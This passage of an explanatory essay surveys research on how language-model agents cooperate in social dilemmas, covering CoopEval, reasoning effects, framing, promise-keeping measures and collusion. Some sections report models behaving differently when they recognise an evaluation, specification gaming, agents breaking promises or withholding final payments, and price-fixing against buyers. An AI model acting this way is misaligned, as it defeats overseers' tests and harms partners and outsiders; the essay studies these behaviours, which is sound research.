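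Cgcal nevertheless won the contest. In the final round, where the leading entries and the rational agent played one another, it came first by Elo and by all three voting rules. MegaMind was designed to choose whichever of several "expert" personalities would best counter the agents it faced. It had ranked first or second by every method in the evaluation phase, but in the final it came fourth by the voting rules and last by Elo, below the rational agent.

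## How do current language models score?

Recent language models nearly always defect when they play a social dilemma once, but many cooperate when the setting gives them a selfish reason to. The most systematic evidence comes from CoopEval, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. CoopEval compares several large models, whereas the Concordia contest ran every entry on one small model.

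The study tested six models. Five were from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning (working through a problem at length before answering) and one without. The sixth was GPT-4o, from May 2024. The models made over 50,000 decisions in the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, the trust game, a three-player public goods game and the Stag Hunt. The prompts left out the games' names and labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on, to discourage models from reciting what they had read. They also told each model to maximise its own total points.

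The models averaged 0.072 across the four social dilemmas, on a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (universal cooperation). All the recent models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about one time in five. It isn't clear that this cooperation reflected kindness, because in some of its explanations GPT-4o noted that one action was better whatever the other player did, then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

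### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues then added cooperation mechanisms, features of the setting that can give self-interested agents a reason to cooperate. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0.

With repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they see what happened in the last three rounds. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. A player who defects gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later round. There are four later rounds on average, so the expected loss is 4. Even if the partner went back to cooperating after three rounds, the expected loss would be 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95, still more than the gain of 1.

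**Reputation.** Players get new partners each round and see a record of how those partners have behaved. Reputation− shows only the partner's own recent games, while Reputation+ also shows the games of the partner's earlier partners, and so on. The extra history can matter because a partner who defected may have been exploiting a cooperator or punishing a defector. One workable rule is to start everyone in good standing, remove that standing only from players who defect against someone who has it, and cooperate only with players who still have it. This rule requires the longer history.

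**Mediation.** Each model proposes a mediator, a public plan for playing on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. The models vote on the proposals, then decide whether to delegate to the winner. A good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, delegating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. If the partner doesn't, delegating yields the same as defecting, so delegating is never worse than defecting.

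**Contracts.** The models propose and vote on contracts that move points between players according to what they do, and then decide whether to accept the winner. Suppose the contract lets anyone who cooperates collect 2 points from the other player. Two cooperators' payments cancel out, and the game becomes:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
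| **Row defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns a player 2 whatever the other does, and defecting earns 1.

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all of these. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of a one-shot game, then mediation, contracts, repetition or Reputation+ can give the players that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, every player would want to carry out its threats if the occasion arose. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round. For Reputation−, and for the three-round memory in the experiments, the proof establishes only an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which a threat may be a bluff.

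The theorem doesn't rule out universal defection, which remains an equilibrium under every mechanism because players can ignore each other's history, refuse to delegate and reject the contract. Experiments are needed to show whether models reach the good equilibrium.

### What the models did with them

The table gives the average normalised scores, with the figures for single games worked out from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues published.

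| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation− | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation+ | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

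The same six players thus score from 0.07 to 0.80 depending on the mechanism, a far wider range than most of the gaps between models in any one setting. The best mechanism also depends on the game. Contracts did much better than repetition in the public goods game but worse in the trust game. In the Stag Hunt, which the averages leave out, contracts did worst of the five mechanisms. Models averaged 3.67 points out of 5 in that game with no mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96 with Reputation−.

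Reputation's poor results in the dilemmas are odd, because models had more relevant information with Reputation+ and cooperated less. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. In a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Emanuel Tewolde suggests that contracts state the new incentives explicitly, whereas with reputation a model has to interpret a history and guess what it predicts. He adds that the models had no way to agree on a shared norm for reading the records. Both explanations are plausible, but some of the behaviour doesn't look strategic. In extra runs of the prisoner's dilemma, models using reputation tended to cooperate more when another round was less likely, although a self-interested player has less reason to cooperate in that case.

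The ranking of the models also changed between mechanisms. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had the highest individual score with repetition (0.65) and with contracts (1.14), but the lowest with both kinds of reputation (0.20 and 0.09), where Qwen3-30B did best. Each match-up ran only three times, so small differences mean little, and the repetition scores are too close to rank with confidence. Gemini's drop of about one point from contracts to reputation is harder to attribute to noise.

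Contracts could also hurt a careless player. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected, though the result varied a lot between runs. Other models scored above 1 at its expense, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice.

Unlike the other mechanisms, mediation and contracts test whether a model can design an arrangement that makes cooperation stable. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other players did. In the trust game, most models achieved this or a weaker kind of stability only 50–67% of the time, while Claude did so 83% of the time. A group adopts only one proposal, so a model that designs poor contracts can still score well by voting for another player's good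 one. To find out which models can design good contracts, a tester has to look at the proposals themselves.

### What happens when successful models spread

People will tend to copy agents that earn more, so Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population that changes with its members' success. All the models start with equal shares. At each of 1,000 steps, the program updates every model's share:

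new share ∝ old share × e^(0.1 × payoff)

If one model's payoff is 2 and another's is 1, the first model's share grows by about 10.5% relative to the second's at each step. As shares change, the partners a model is likely to meet also change, which changes its payoff.

With no mechanism, this selection lowered the average score from 0.072 to 0.021. GPT-4o had been giving points away to defectors, and once it was gone there was nobody left to exploit. With a mechanism, selection had the opposite effect. The average rose from 0.587 to 0.992 with repetition, from 0.695 to 1.000 with mediation and from 0.801 to 0.999 with contracts. (There are no such runs for reputation, because players who keep changing partners don't produce the table of match-up payoffs that the simulation needs.)

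These scores are encouraging, but no model learned anything in these runs. The program only changed how common each model was, so a score of 0.992 describes the surviving models rather than all six that started. It suggests that principals who chose among these models by their results in these games would end up with agents that cooperate. An agent built to exploit the mechanism might change that. In one public goods run with contracts, Qwen3-30B went from second-best to second-worst as the population around it changed, so a model's rank can depend on which other models remain, even when the game stays the same.

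### Telling a model that its partner is similar

A player who knows that its partner usually makes the same choice might reasonably cooperate even in a single round. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium based on this idea. Let *b* be the probability that the partner switches strategy if the player does. If both are cooperating and get 2 each, a player who switches to defection expects 1 × *b* + 3 × (1 − *b*), or 3 − 2*b*, which is worse than 2 if *b* is above 1/2. If both are defecting and get 1 each, a player who switches to cooperation expects 2*b*, which is better than 1 if *b* is above 1/2. So when *b* is above 1/2, mutual cooperation is the only stable outcome of this kind.

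Nine models each received a similarity score between 0% and 100% and made a single choice in the prisoner's dilemma. With no mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of samples, and never at 100%. The rates are approximate because there were only ten samples for each decision, but the change in most models is large enough to be clear.

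It's less clear that the models had good reason to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues told five of them which test the similarity score came from, but the choice of test made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly disregarded such meaningless scores, but when the score reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

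Kundu and colleagues calculated real scores from the models' answers to other tests, and the scores depended heavily on which test they used, even though the models and payoffs stayed the same. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models agreed so little that they almost always defected. On either moral dilemmas or a personality test, they agreed enough to recover more than 70% of the possible gain from cooperation.

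### Does stronger reasoning help?

Older tests gave mixed hints about what to expect from more capable models. In Welfare Diplomacy (Mukobi and colleagues, 2023), a modified version of the board game Diplomacy, players balance military conquest against domestic welfare. The language-model agents tested achieved high total welfare but were easy to exploit, like the unconditional cooperator. In GovSim (Piatti and colleagues, 2024), a simulation, agents share a resource that runs out if they take too much. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller models in GovSim consistently used up the resource despite good intentions. That looks like a lack of skill, which a better model might fix.

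Several of the reasoning models that came later cooperated less. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tested GPT-4o in a one-shot public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 2. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 trials, but in only 33% when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half. The content of the reasoning, as well as the amount, may have reduced cooperation, since GPT-4o devised the steps itself and in one example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest".

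They also compared four pairs of models from the same companies. The table shows how many times out of 100 each one cooperated.

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

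In every pair, the model with reasoning cooperated less than the one without, but which company made the model mattered as much. In the prisoner's dilemma, DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always cooperated even with reasoning.

In groups of four that played for ten rounds, four copies of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average and four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o gradually cooperated less. When someone had taken points from a third player, o1 punished them at its own expense in 59 trials out of 100, compared with 98 for GPT-4o. Hadfield would count o1's lower rate as failing to help maintain the group's rules.

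Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied that upkeep over a longer period. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each copy chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6. In the group that allowed rewards and punishments, members could spend 1 token to give another member 1 token or to take 3 away. Each agent earned 52 tokens per round if everyone cooperated fully and 40 if everyone free-rode. The table counts an agent as a free-rider whenever it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

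| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 69% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 | 30% |

People in an earlier experiment with a similar design contributed 18.3 tokens on average, so Llama-3.3-70B, a model without special training in reasoning, did about as well. But people relied mostly on punishment, whereas every model in the study preferred rewards.

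The o3-mini results don't fully fit the claim that reasoning makes models selfish. Average contributions rose with each increase in reasoning, and the medium setting had no free-riders. At the high setting, agents contributed more than twice as much as o1-mini but ended with fewer tokens, probably because they punished more and each punishment destroyed 4 tokens. That result comes from a single run, but it shows why contributions alone are a poor measure of how well a group does.

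In CoopEval, reasoning made very little difference to Gemini 3 Flash, the only model tested both with and without it. The model scored 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without in the repeated games, and 0.87 with and 0.85 without when mediation was available. Both versions defected when there was no mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, which would make the label "non-reasoning" much less meaningful than it was in early 2025. Not every recent model defects by default, however. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout, run without reasoning, cooperated almost 100% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. But a model that cooperates may cooperate much less when given a longer history. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated 99% of the time when given one past round and 25%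 when given 80.

Reasoning can help a model use what it knows about its partner. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play many two-player games repeatedly. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes GPT-4 as particularly unforgiving in such games. After its partner defected once, it kept defecting, even if the partner went back to cooperating. The same strategy sustains cooperation in the proof for repetition, but one mistake by a partner ends cooperation permanently. The survey also describes a remedy called social chain-of-thought, in which the model predicts the other player's move before choosing its own. This is meant to help the model act on its predictions.

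The most recent comparison, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), also favours the newer models in one respect. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o first played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners, and then Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 did the same. The older models responded to how generously the partner played, its stated reputation and even pictures of its facial expression. The newer ones relied mainly on the partner's play and reputation.

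Both generations also played a harmony game, where cooperating is best for a player whatever the other does, and defecting helps nobody. The newer models cooperated almost uniformly, but the older ones had not. In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, when the partner could no longer respond, some of the newer models systematically defected while others kept cooperating. De Melo and colleagues point out that the generations differ in training data, scale and safety training as well as in reasoning, so reasoning may not explain the differences in behavior.

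### Is one-shot defection a failure?

By Tilli's definition, the answer depends on the agent's goals. CoopEval told its models to maximise their own points, and in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without a mechanism, no move serves both that goal and the group. The standard analysis therefore treats defecting as correct play, so a score near 0 there isn't evidence that a model lacks skill. GPT-4o cooperated more than the other models and had the lowest individual score, −0.13, partly because it didn't act on its own conclusions.

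Li and Shirado's prompts described the points but stated no goal, so a refusal to cooperate in their study is better evidence of a model's inclinations. GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time in their prisoner's dilemma and about half the time in CoopEval's, although their payoffs were just CoopEval's multiplied by 100. CoopEval told GPT-4o to maximise its own points, asked it to reason step by step and had it give probabilities instead of a choice. Any of these could explain the difference, so GPT-4o's cooperation rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

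Calling one-shot defection correct is open to a reasonable objection. If two copies of a model both defect, each principal gets 1 when both could have had 2, and it seems strange to call reasoning successful when it reliably does worse against itself. Under evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose, the agent should cooperate if the similarity is strong enough. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what the choice brings about, it should defect even against an exact copy. Kundu and colleagues doubt that they can settle which theory is right. They cite Anthropic's 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to have attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. If that trend continues, one-shot defection against similar partners could become less common even if models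 don't become kinder.

A model's failure to cooperate is harder to excuse when cooperation clearly pays. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 with mediation, and Tewolde and colleagues found that it often didn't delegate to the mediator the group had chosen. Delegating to a well-designed mediator is never worse than defecting, so this is a failure even by selfish standards. Settings like mediation and the harmony game are better for measuring capability, while one-shot dilemmas are more useful for studying propensity, provided the prompt doesn't tell the model what goal to pursue.

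## Do the scores predict behaviour outside the tests?

In CoopEval, each model chose between labelled actions, and the prompt listed every payoff. An agent that negotiates a lease has no such list, so its principal needs to know whether a good test score predicts how it will behave. In a 2025 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Tilli argued that such scores don't justify confidence about the real world. She proposed measuring the properties that lead agents to cooperate or not, and developed the idea in *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, written for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

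### Too simple or too hard to interpret

Tilli's first complaint is that the classic games are so simple that their results may not carry over to other settings. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks also miss whole categories of risk, including agents that want to coordinate but fail, because they use a single game or a narrow class such as social dilemmas.

More complex games create a different problem, because a tester can no longer separate cooperativeness from general reasoning. Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Game-theoretic LLM*, had four models from 2024 play ten games, with ten trials of each, and counted how often they reached a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model did so in at least nine trials. In another game with the same conflict but more options, two firms each chose one of six levels of output. The equilibrium paid them 6 each, although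 both could have had 7 by producing less. OpenAI's o1 reached the equilibrium in seven trials and the other models in three or fewer. A model that chose the lower output may have done so to benefit both firms, or it may have failed to find the equilibrium in a table with 36 cells.

### The same game in a different story

In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) tested whether models respond to a game's payoffs or to the story around it. They used four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the harmony game, where a player never gains by defecting. They set each game in five stories, such as a summit between two countries, a meeting of two chief executives and a chat between friends. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 played each of the 20 combinations 300 times.

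GPT-4 mostly cooperated in the Stag Hunt and the harmony game and mostly defected in the other two games, but it cooperated in all four when its co-player was a friend. GPT-3.5's choices depended more on the story than on the payoffs.

The friendship result is less damaging than it looks, because the stories changed the model's goal as well as the wording. The goal in the friendship prompt was to choose whatever would most benefit the friendship, while the goal in the business prompt was to seek the largest profit for the firm. A fairer comparison is between the executive and the diplomat, who both pursue their own side's gain and have neutral relations with the other side. Llama 2 defected significantly more often as an executive than as a diplomat in three of the four games, though some of the differences between stories were small.

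Those models date from 2023 or earlier, but newer ones are still sensitive to framing. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that cooperation depends on the size of the payoffs, even though multiplying them all by the same positive number does not change the strategic problem.

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, placed GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a fictional economy where each copy of a model earns credits by completing tasks and pays 10 credits per round for upkeep. A copy whose balance falls below zero shuts down permanently. In some trials, a model could accept its own shutdown to give another copy 10,000 extra credits. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted when the prompt called the other copy its "continuation", but almost never when an otherwise identical description called it a "fork".

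Models can also fail to adjust how much they cooperate when conditions change, and an average cooperation rate would not show this. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when their partners changed. Most of the models showed no such drop. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a game designed to study climate policy, in which players share a risk of loss. When asked separately, several models ranked two choices correctly and changed their ranking as the risk changed, but in the game they kept contributing the same amount.

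Familiarity may explain some of this, since models have probably read about the classic games in training. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain some of its choices, it tended to mistake other games for the prisoner's dilemma. In one Stag Hunt it made this mistake and still cooperated. Hua and colleagues found that models played worse when the numbers changed, even if the solution stayed the same. The models may have been relying partly on memory, though weak arithmetic could also explain the result. A model can still recognise familiar payoffs when the game's name is left out, as it was in CoopEval.

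### Cooperation from weak strategy

Hua and colleagues also let the models exchange four rounds of non-binding messages before playing. The table shows how many of the ten prisoner's dilemma trials ended in mutual defection.

| Model | Without messages | After messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 1 |
| o1 | 10 | 9 |

Hua and colleagues conclude that every model except o1 trusted its opponent's statements too much. But these models may also have been keeping their own promises, which most people would consider a virtue. Each player has to trust its opponent and is also trusted by it, so we can't tell from the game whether a model was being gullible or honest.

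Their escalation game gives clearer evidence of weak strategy. Alice can stop at once, leaving both players with 0, or escalate. If she escalates, Bob can back down, which gives Alice 1 and Bob −2. If he escalates too, Alice does best by escalating again, which gives each player −1. Bob therefore loses less by escalating, so Alice should stop at the start. When the players couldn't exchange messages, o1 stopped at the start in all ten trials, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus in two each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. In one explanation, Opus reasoned that escalating gave it a chance of winning 1, but overlooked that Bob had no reason to back down. A tester who saw only its moves might have mistaken this error for aggression.

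More recent models appear less naive. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents traded as customers and suppliers. They retaliated against defection in at least 89.5% of the games where it arose, and seldom kept honouring a contract while the other side exploited them. This weakens the objection that models can't play strategically, but it supports Tilli's warning about false reassurance, because the agreeable behaviour of the 2024 models would have been a poor predictor of how their successors behaved.

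### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being evaluated. Tilli cites several papers on this, including *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* by Needham and colleagues (2025). She considers staged dilemmas particularly vulnerable to this because they look so unlike the work agents currently do.

Perrault and Wilder used a language model to search 400 responses from each of their three models for signs that the model had recognised the test. They had it flag any mention of a test or simulation in the reasoning or stated rationale, and they agreed with its labels in 95% of the 50 cases they checked. In one condition, the prompt included an explicit statement that this was an evaluation.

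| Model | Ordinary prompt | Choices visible to future partners | Told it is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 5% | 29% |

GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned a test in 4 of its 400 responses across all conditions. Most responses didn't mention the test even when the prompt had just announced it, so these figures are minimum estimates of how often models recognise a test.

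Behaviour also changed when models were told in the prompt that they were being evaluated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became much less generous, and Claude Fable 5.1 began to favour copies of itself. However, the same prompt defined success as a high average number of credits, so the models may have been responding to the new goal.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic that avoids this problem. Researchers adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally so that it was less likely to express awareness of being tested. It then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it. This is better evidence that recognising a test can make a model look safer than it is, although the scenarios didn't test cooperation.

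Perrault and Wilder nevertheless warn against dismissing a model's behaviour as "not real" just because the model inferred what the tester wanted. Language models constantly infer what people expect of them, and would presumably also do so outside tests, for example when negotiating a lease.

### Measuring properties instead

Tilli proposes instead that some studies measure how strongly an agent has a particular property, while others establish how that property affects what happens among agents. She cites *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), the paper that introduced GovSim, as an example of the second kind. Its agents managed the shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

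Testers can examine one property through many different tasks, which makes it easier to rule out the effects of framing or reasoning skill. Some of those tasks may also look less like tests. Her list, which came from a 2025 workshop, has five clusters of properties, and the table gives one property from each.

| Cluster | Example | What it might help to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental motivational drivers | How much the agent discounts later rewards | Whether the threat of retaliation deters it |
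| Modelling itself and others | Whether it can assess itself accurately | Whether it misjudges how a partner will act |
| Communication and commitments | Whether it keeps its promises | Whether a partner can safely act first |
| Normative intelligence and behaviour | Whether it can propose new institutions | Whether a group can repair rules that fail |
| Strategic intelligence and behaviour | Whether it responds consistently to the same game | Whether one result carries over to another setting |

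How much an agent discounts future points can decide whether tit-for-tat deters it from defecting. If another round is 90% likely, defecting once gains 2 points now and loses an expected 2.7 in the next round. An agent that values next round's points at 70% of this round's will count that loss as 1.89, which is less than the 2 points gained, and defect.

There is already some evidence on the other clusters. In a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Emanuel Tewolde reports that models tend to overestimate how similar they are to other models, which could lead them to cooperate with partners that then defect. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies institutions by letting groups of five GovSim agents govern themselves with laws that the simulation can execute. To study consistency, researchers can measure the same framing effects that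 make staged dilemmas unreliable.

Generosity and concern for reputation look the same in an ordinary game, so in some trials Perrault and Wilder told the models that future partners would see their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol then placed more value on its partner's credits and gave up more of the tasks it preferred, so part of its generosity depended on reputation. Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed. It already valued almost every partner's credits as highly as its own, though it was more willing to let a partner shut down if that partner spent its spare credits on video games. One would expect Sol, but not Fable, to be less generous where nobody records its choices.

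Reading a model's explanations cannot adequately replace such experiments, because several changes in Sol's behaviour barely appeared in the summaries of its reasoning.

### Keeping a promise, from definition to prediction

Under Tilli's definition, a trustworthy agent keeps its commitments even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, and avoids commitments it may be unable to keep. These two behaviours need separate tests. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise things their deployment doesn't allow them to do. For instance, an agent that can't start a conversation can't keep a promise to send a reminder tomorrow, however honest it is.

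A tester also has to decide when a promise lapses. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), smaller models kept promises after the person they had made them to released them, while larger or reasoning models dropped promises when anybody told them to. A workable measure of the first half of Tilli's definition is therefore:

*k* = share of promises kept, when the agent can keep them, the promisee has not released it, and breaking them would pay

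A test item could use the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both players promise to cooperate, and the partner moves first. If the agent sees that its partner has cooperated, it can keep its promise and get 3 or break it and get 5. Since the partner has already acted, the agent doesn't need to trust it, which removes the ambiguity in Hua and colleagues' result.

The tester should then run the same game without promises. If the agent cooperates in 30 of 100 trials without a promise and 80 of 100 with one, its *k* is 0.8, but only 50 percentage points of that come from the promise. The rest may reflect altruism or habit. The tester should also use a separate question to check that the agent knows which move has the higher payoff, and can vary the story and the gain from breaking the promise.

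Some recent tests include parts of this design. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) uses one-shot games with public announcements, lists every opportunity to break a promise, and sorts the breaches by how they affect the agent and the group. *When Agents Lie* (2026) extends this to repeated games and adds a private planning stage, so that researchers can tell whether an agent intended to break a promise when making it.

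The value of *k* predicts whether a self-interested partner will cooperate when it knows *k* and has to move first. The partner expects 3*k* points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates only if *k* is above 1/3. If *k* is 0.8, the partner expects 2.4 points from cooperating, and the pair's expected total is 5.8. If *k* is 0.3, it expects only 0.9 from cooperating, so it defects and the total is 2. A small drop in trustworthiness can therefore end cooperation completely if it takes *k* below 1/3, and a tester who assumed that outcomes decline gradually would miss this.

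The contracting study shows why a single average may not be enough. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 83% of turns but defected in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after the supplier had delivered everything. An agent that always paid the first five of six instalments and withheld the last would also comply in 83% of turns. That average makes the agent look fairly reliable, but it doesn't show a supplier that the risk comes at the end.

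Broken commitments also matter in joint work. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who created the CooperBench coding test, report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under conditions where agents solved three. According to the CooperBench documentation, broken commitments account for 32% of coordination failures. Coding partners have no obvious reason to cheat each other, so these failures probably come more from losing track of a plan than from temptation. An agent with a high *k* in the game above could still be an unreliable colleague.

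### Could a list of properties be complete?

This is an example of Tilli's own worry that if researchers leave out or misdefine an important property, their earlier predictions may be worthless.

Properties can also interact. Sending a credible message depends partly on understanding the recipient, and how easily others can exploit an agent depends on what it assumes about strangers. An agent may have a property in one group but not in another.

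*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a formal version of this objection. It models agents as programs that exchange messages, and constructs pairs in which each agent is safe on every input but the two together are not. The proof rules out any general guarantee based on testing agents one at a time, though it doesn't show that such pairs are common. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reaches a similar conclusion from real events.

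Tilli's 2026 version partly addresses this by including interactive properties, which appear only in relation to other agents. In *The Science of Agent Networks*, a call for research that builds on her work, the Cooperative AI Foundation also requests studies of groups that develop goals or abilities nobody could predict from their members.

Her main reply is that simulations can test the predictions. Researchers could measure *k* for several models, predict which pairs will trade successfully, and then let them trade. If pairs with a high *k* still failed, they would know to look for a missing factor, such as the ability to recognise a trustworthy partner. Staged dilemmas are more useful for testing predictions this way than for producing scores, because they can prove a theory wrong.

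However, a simulation may itself be sensitive to framing, and models may recognise it as a test, so a prediction that holds in the simulation could still fail outside it. Perrault and Wilder call for evidence about when results from simplified tests predict behaviour in much more realistic ones. They also expect future models to have more stable dispositions, because developers will want agents that can work as long-term employees. Test results may become better predictors if this forecast about how companies will train their models is correct.

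### What a good benchmark needs

In its *Guidelines for Benchmarks and Evaluations*, the Cooperative AI Foundation sets out what it expects from researchers seeking funding for new tests. They must give a theoretical justification for their metrics, choose a level of complexity that suits the property being measured, and explain why an existing benchmark isn't adequate. They must also consider how easily others can exploit the agent, and state whether it plays against copies of itself or a range of co-players. If they build uncooperative agents to check that a test works, those agents should have flaws that realistic training could produce.

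Applicants must also explain why AI progress won't soon make the test too easy. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests a sliding scale of difficulty, so the test can still distinguish between agents as they improve. For a skill such as finding a good bargain, a tester could add issues, parties or hidden information.

Promise-keeping needs a different kind of scale, because a more capable agent won't necessarily keep more promises. The tester can raise the gain from breaking a promise until the agent breaks it. An agent that keeps a promise when breaking it would gain 2 points may break it for 200, and a principal deciding how much money to entrust to the agent would want to know that threshold.

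## Can better cooperation among agents harm others?

Better cooperation among agents can reduce welfare if they gain at the expense of people outside the group. For example, an agent that reliably keeps its promises would be as useful to a cartel as to an honest business partner. Agents can also use the skills involved in cooperation to deceive or threaten a partner.

### When the gains come from outsiders

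Suppose two sellers offer four buyers the same product, which costs nothing to make. Each buyer wants one unit, and they would pay at most £8, £5, £1.50 and £1.50 respectively. While the sellers compete, both charge £1 and all four buyers buy. Then the sellers agree to charge £5, and only the first two buyers still buy. A buyer's payoff is what the product is worth to them minus what they pay.

| | Each seller | Both sellers | All buyers | Total |
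|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competing at £1** | 2 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| **Fixing the price at £5** | 5 | 10 | 3 | 13 |

The buyers lose £9, of which £6 goes to the sellers. The other £3 is lost because two people who each valued the product at £1.50 no longer get it.

The sellers are cooperating with each other in the usual sense. Either could cut its price to £4, serve both remaining buyers and earn £8, so each has a reason to defect. If a cut permanently brings back the £1 price, a seller who defects gains £3 now and loses £3 in every later round. The agreement can hold if another round is at least 50% likely.

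A metric that counts only the players rewards the sellers for fixing the price. Their normalised score is 0 when they compete and 1 when they fix the price. Changing the welfare function doesn't help if it still leaves out the buyers, because fixing the price raises the product of the sellers' payoffs from 4 to 25 and the worse-off seller's payoff from 2 to 5. When the sum of payoffs includes the buyers, fixing the price raises welfare regret from 0 to 3.

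The cooperation mechanisms that raised scores in CoopEval would help the sellers too. For example, a contract that made either seller pay the other £4 for undercutting would remove the temptation even in a single round.

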